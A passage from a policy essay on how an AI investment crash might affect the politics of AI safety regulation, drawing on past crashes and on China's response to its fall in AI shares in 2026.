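The slump would meanwhile remove the main argument for leniency, that the economy will stop without AI investment, because the investment would have collapsed and the economy would have carried on. Rules would also reduce growth by less. When AI investment was 4% of GDP, the testing rule that displaced 5% of it took about 0.12 points off growth, after subtracting imports. If that investment has fallen to 2% of GDP, the same rule takes off about 0.06 points. AI companies would also have less money to spend on elections. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) wants reformers to prepare their policies in advance, and in *What to Do If the AI Bubble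 Bursts*, Hendrix (2026) reports Ramzanali's view that a crash would be a "significant policy opportunity".

Leicht is less hopeful in *Bubble Politics*. He expects the core investments in AI progress to survive a crash but fears that the policy debate will recover less well. Legislators who conclude that AI was only a bubble may decide that its dangers were imaginary too. They would be wrong, because stock prices reflect expected profits, not what models can do. According to Baker, China's AI stock index fell by 40% even as Chinese AI was gaining global market share.

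How a government treats safety rules in a slump probably depends on how deep the slump is and how long it has lasted. In the first months, or in a mild downturn, officials still have investment to lose and will want to protect it. In a depression, which Block treated as an exception, little investment is left to lose. A mild slump may therefore be worse for safety rules than a severe one.

Past crashes led to stricter laws, but those laws dealt with whatever people blamed for the crash. Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the Enron fraud, and the rules on banks in 2010. After an AI crash, it would be more likely to regulate debt and accounting than to require tests of whether AI models can help make biological weapons. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* argues that light regulation helped inflate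 the boom, which could link a crash to safety rules. But the safety rules in dispute would have cost too little to hold back investment, so their absence probably did not inflate the boom.

China provides an early test. On 3 November 2026, after the country's AI shares had crashed, its planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, so the crash did not make the government promise leniency. But the whole index of AI shares had been worth only $1.2 trillion, less than a quarter of Nvidia's value. An American crash would put far more household wealth and tax revenue at risk, and American voters can remove their government.
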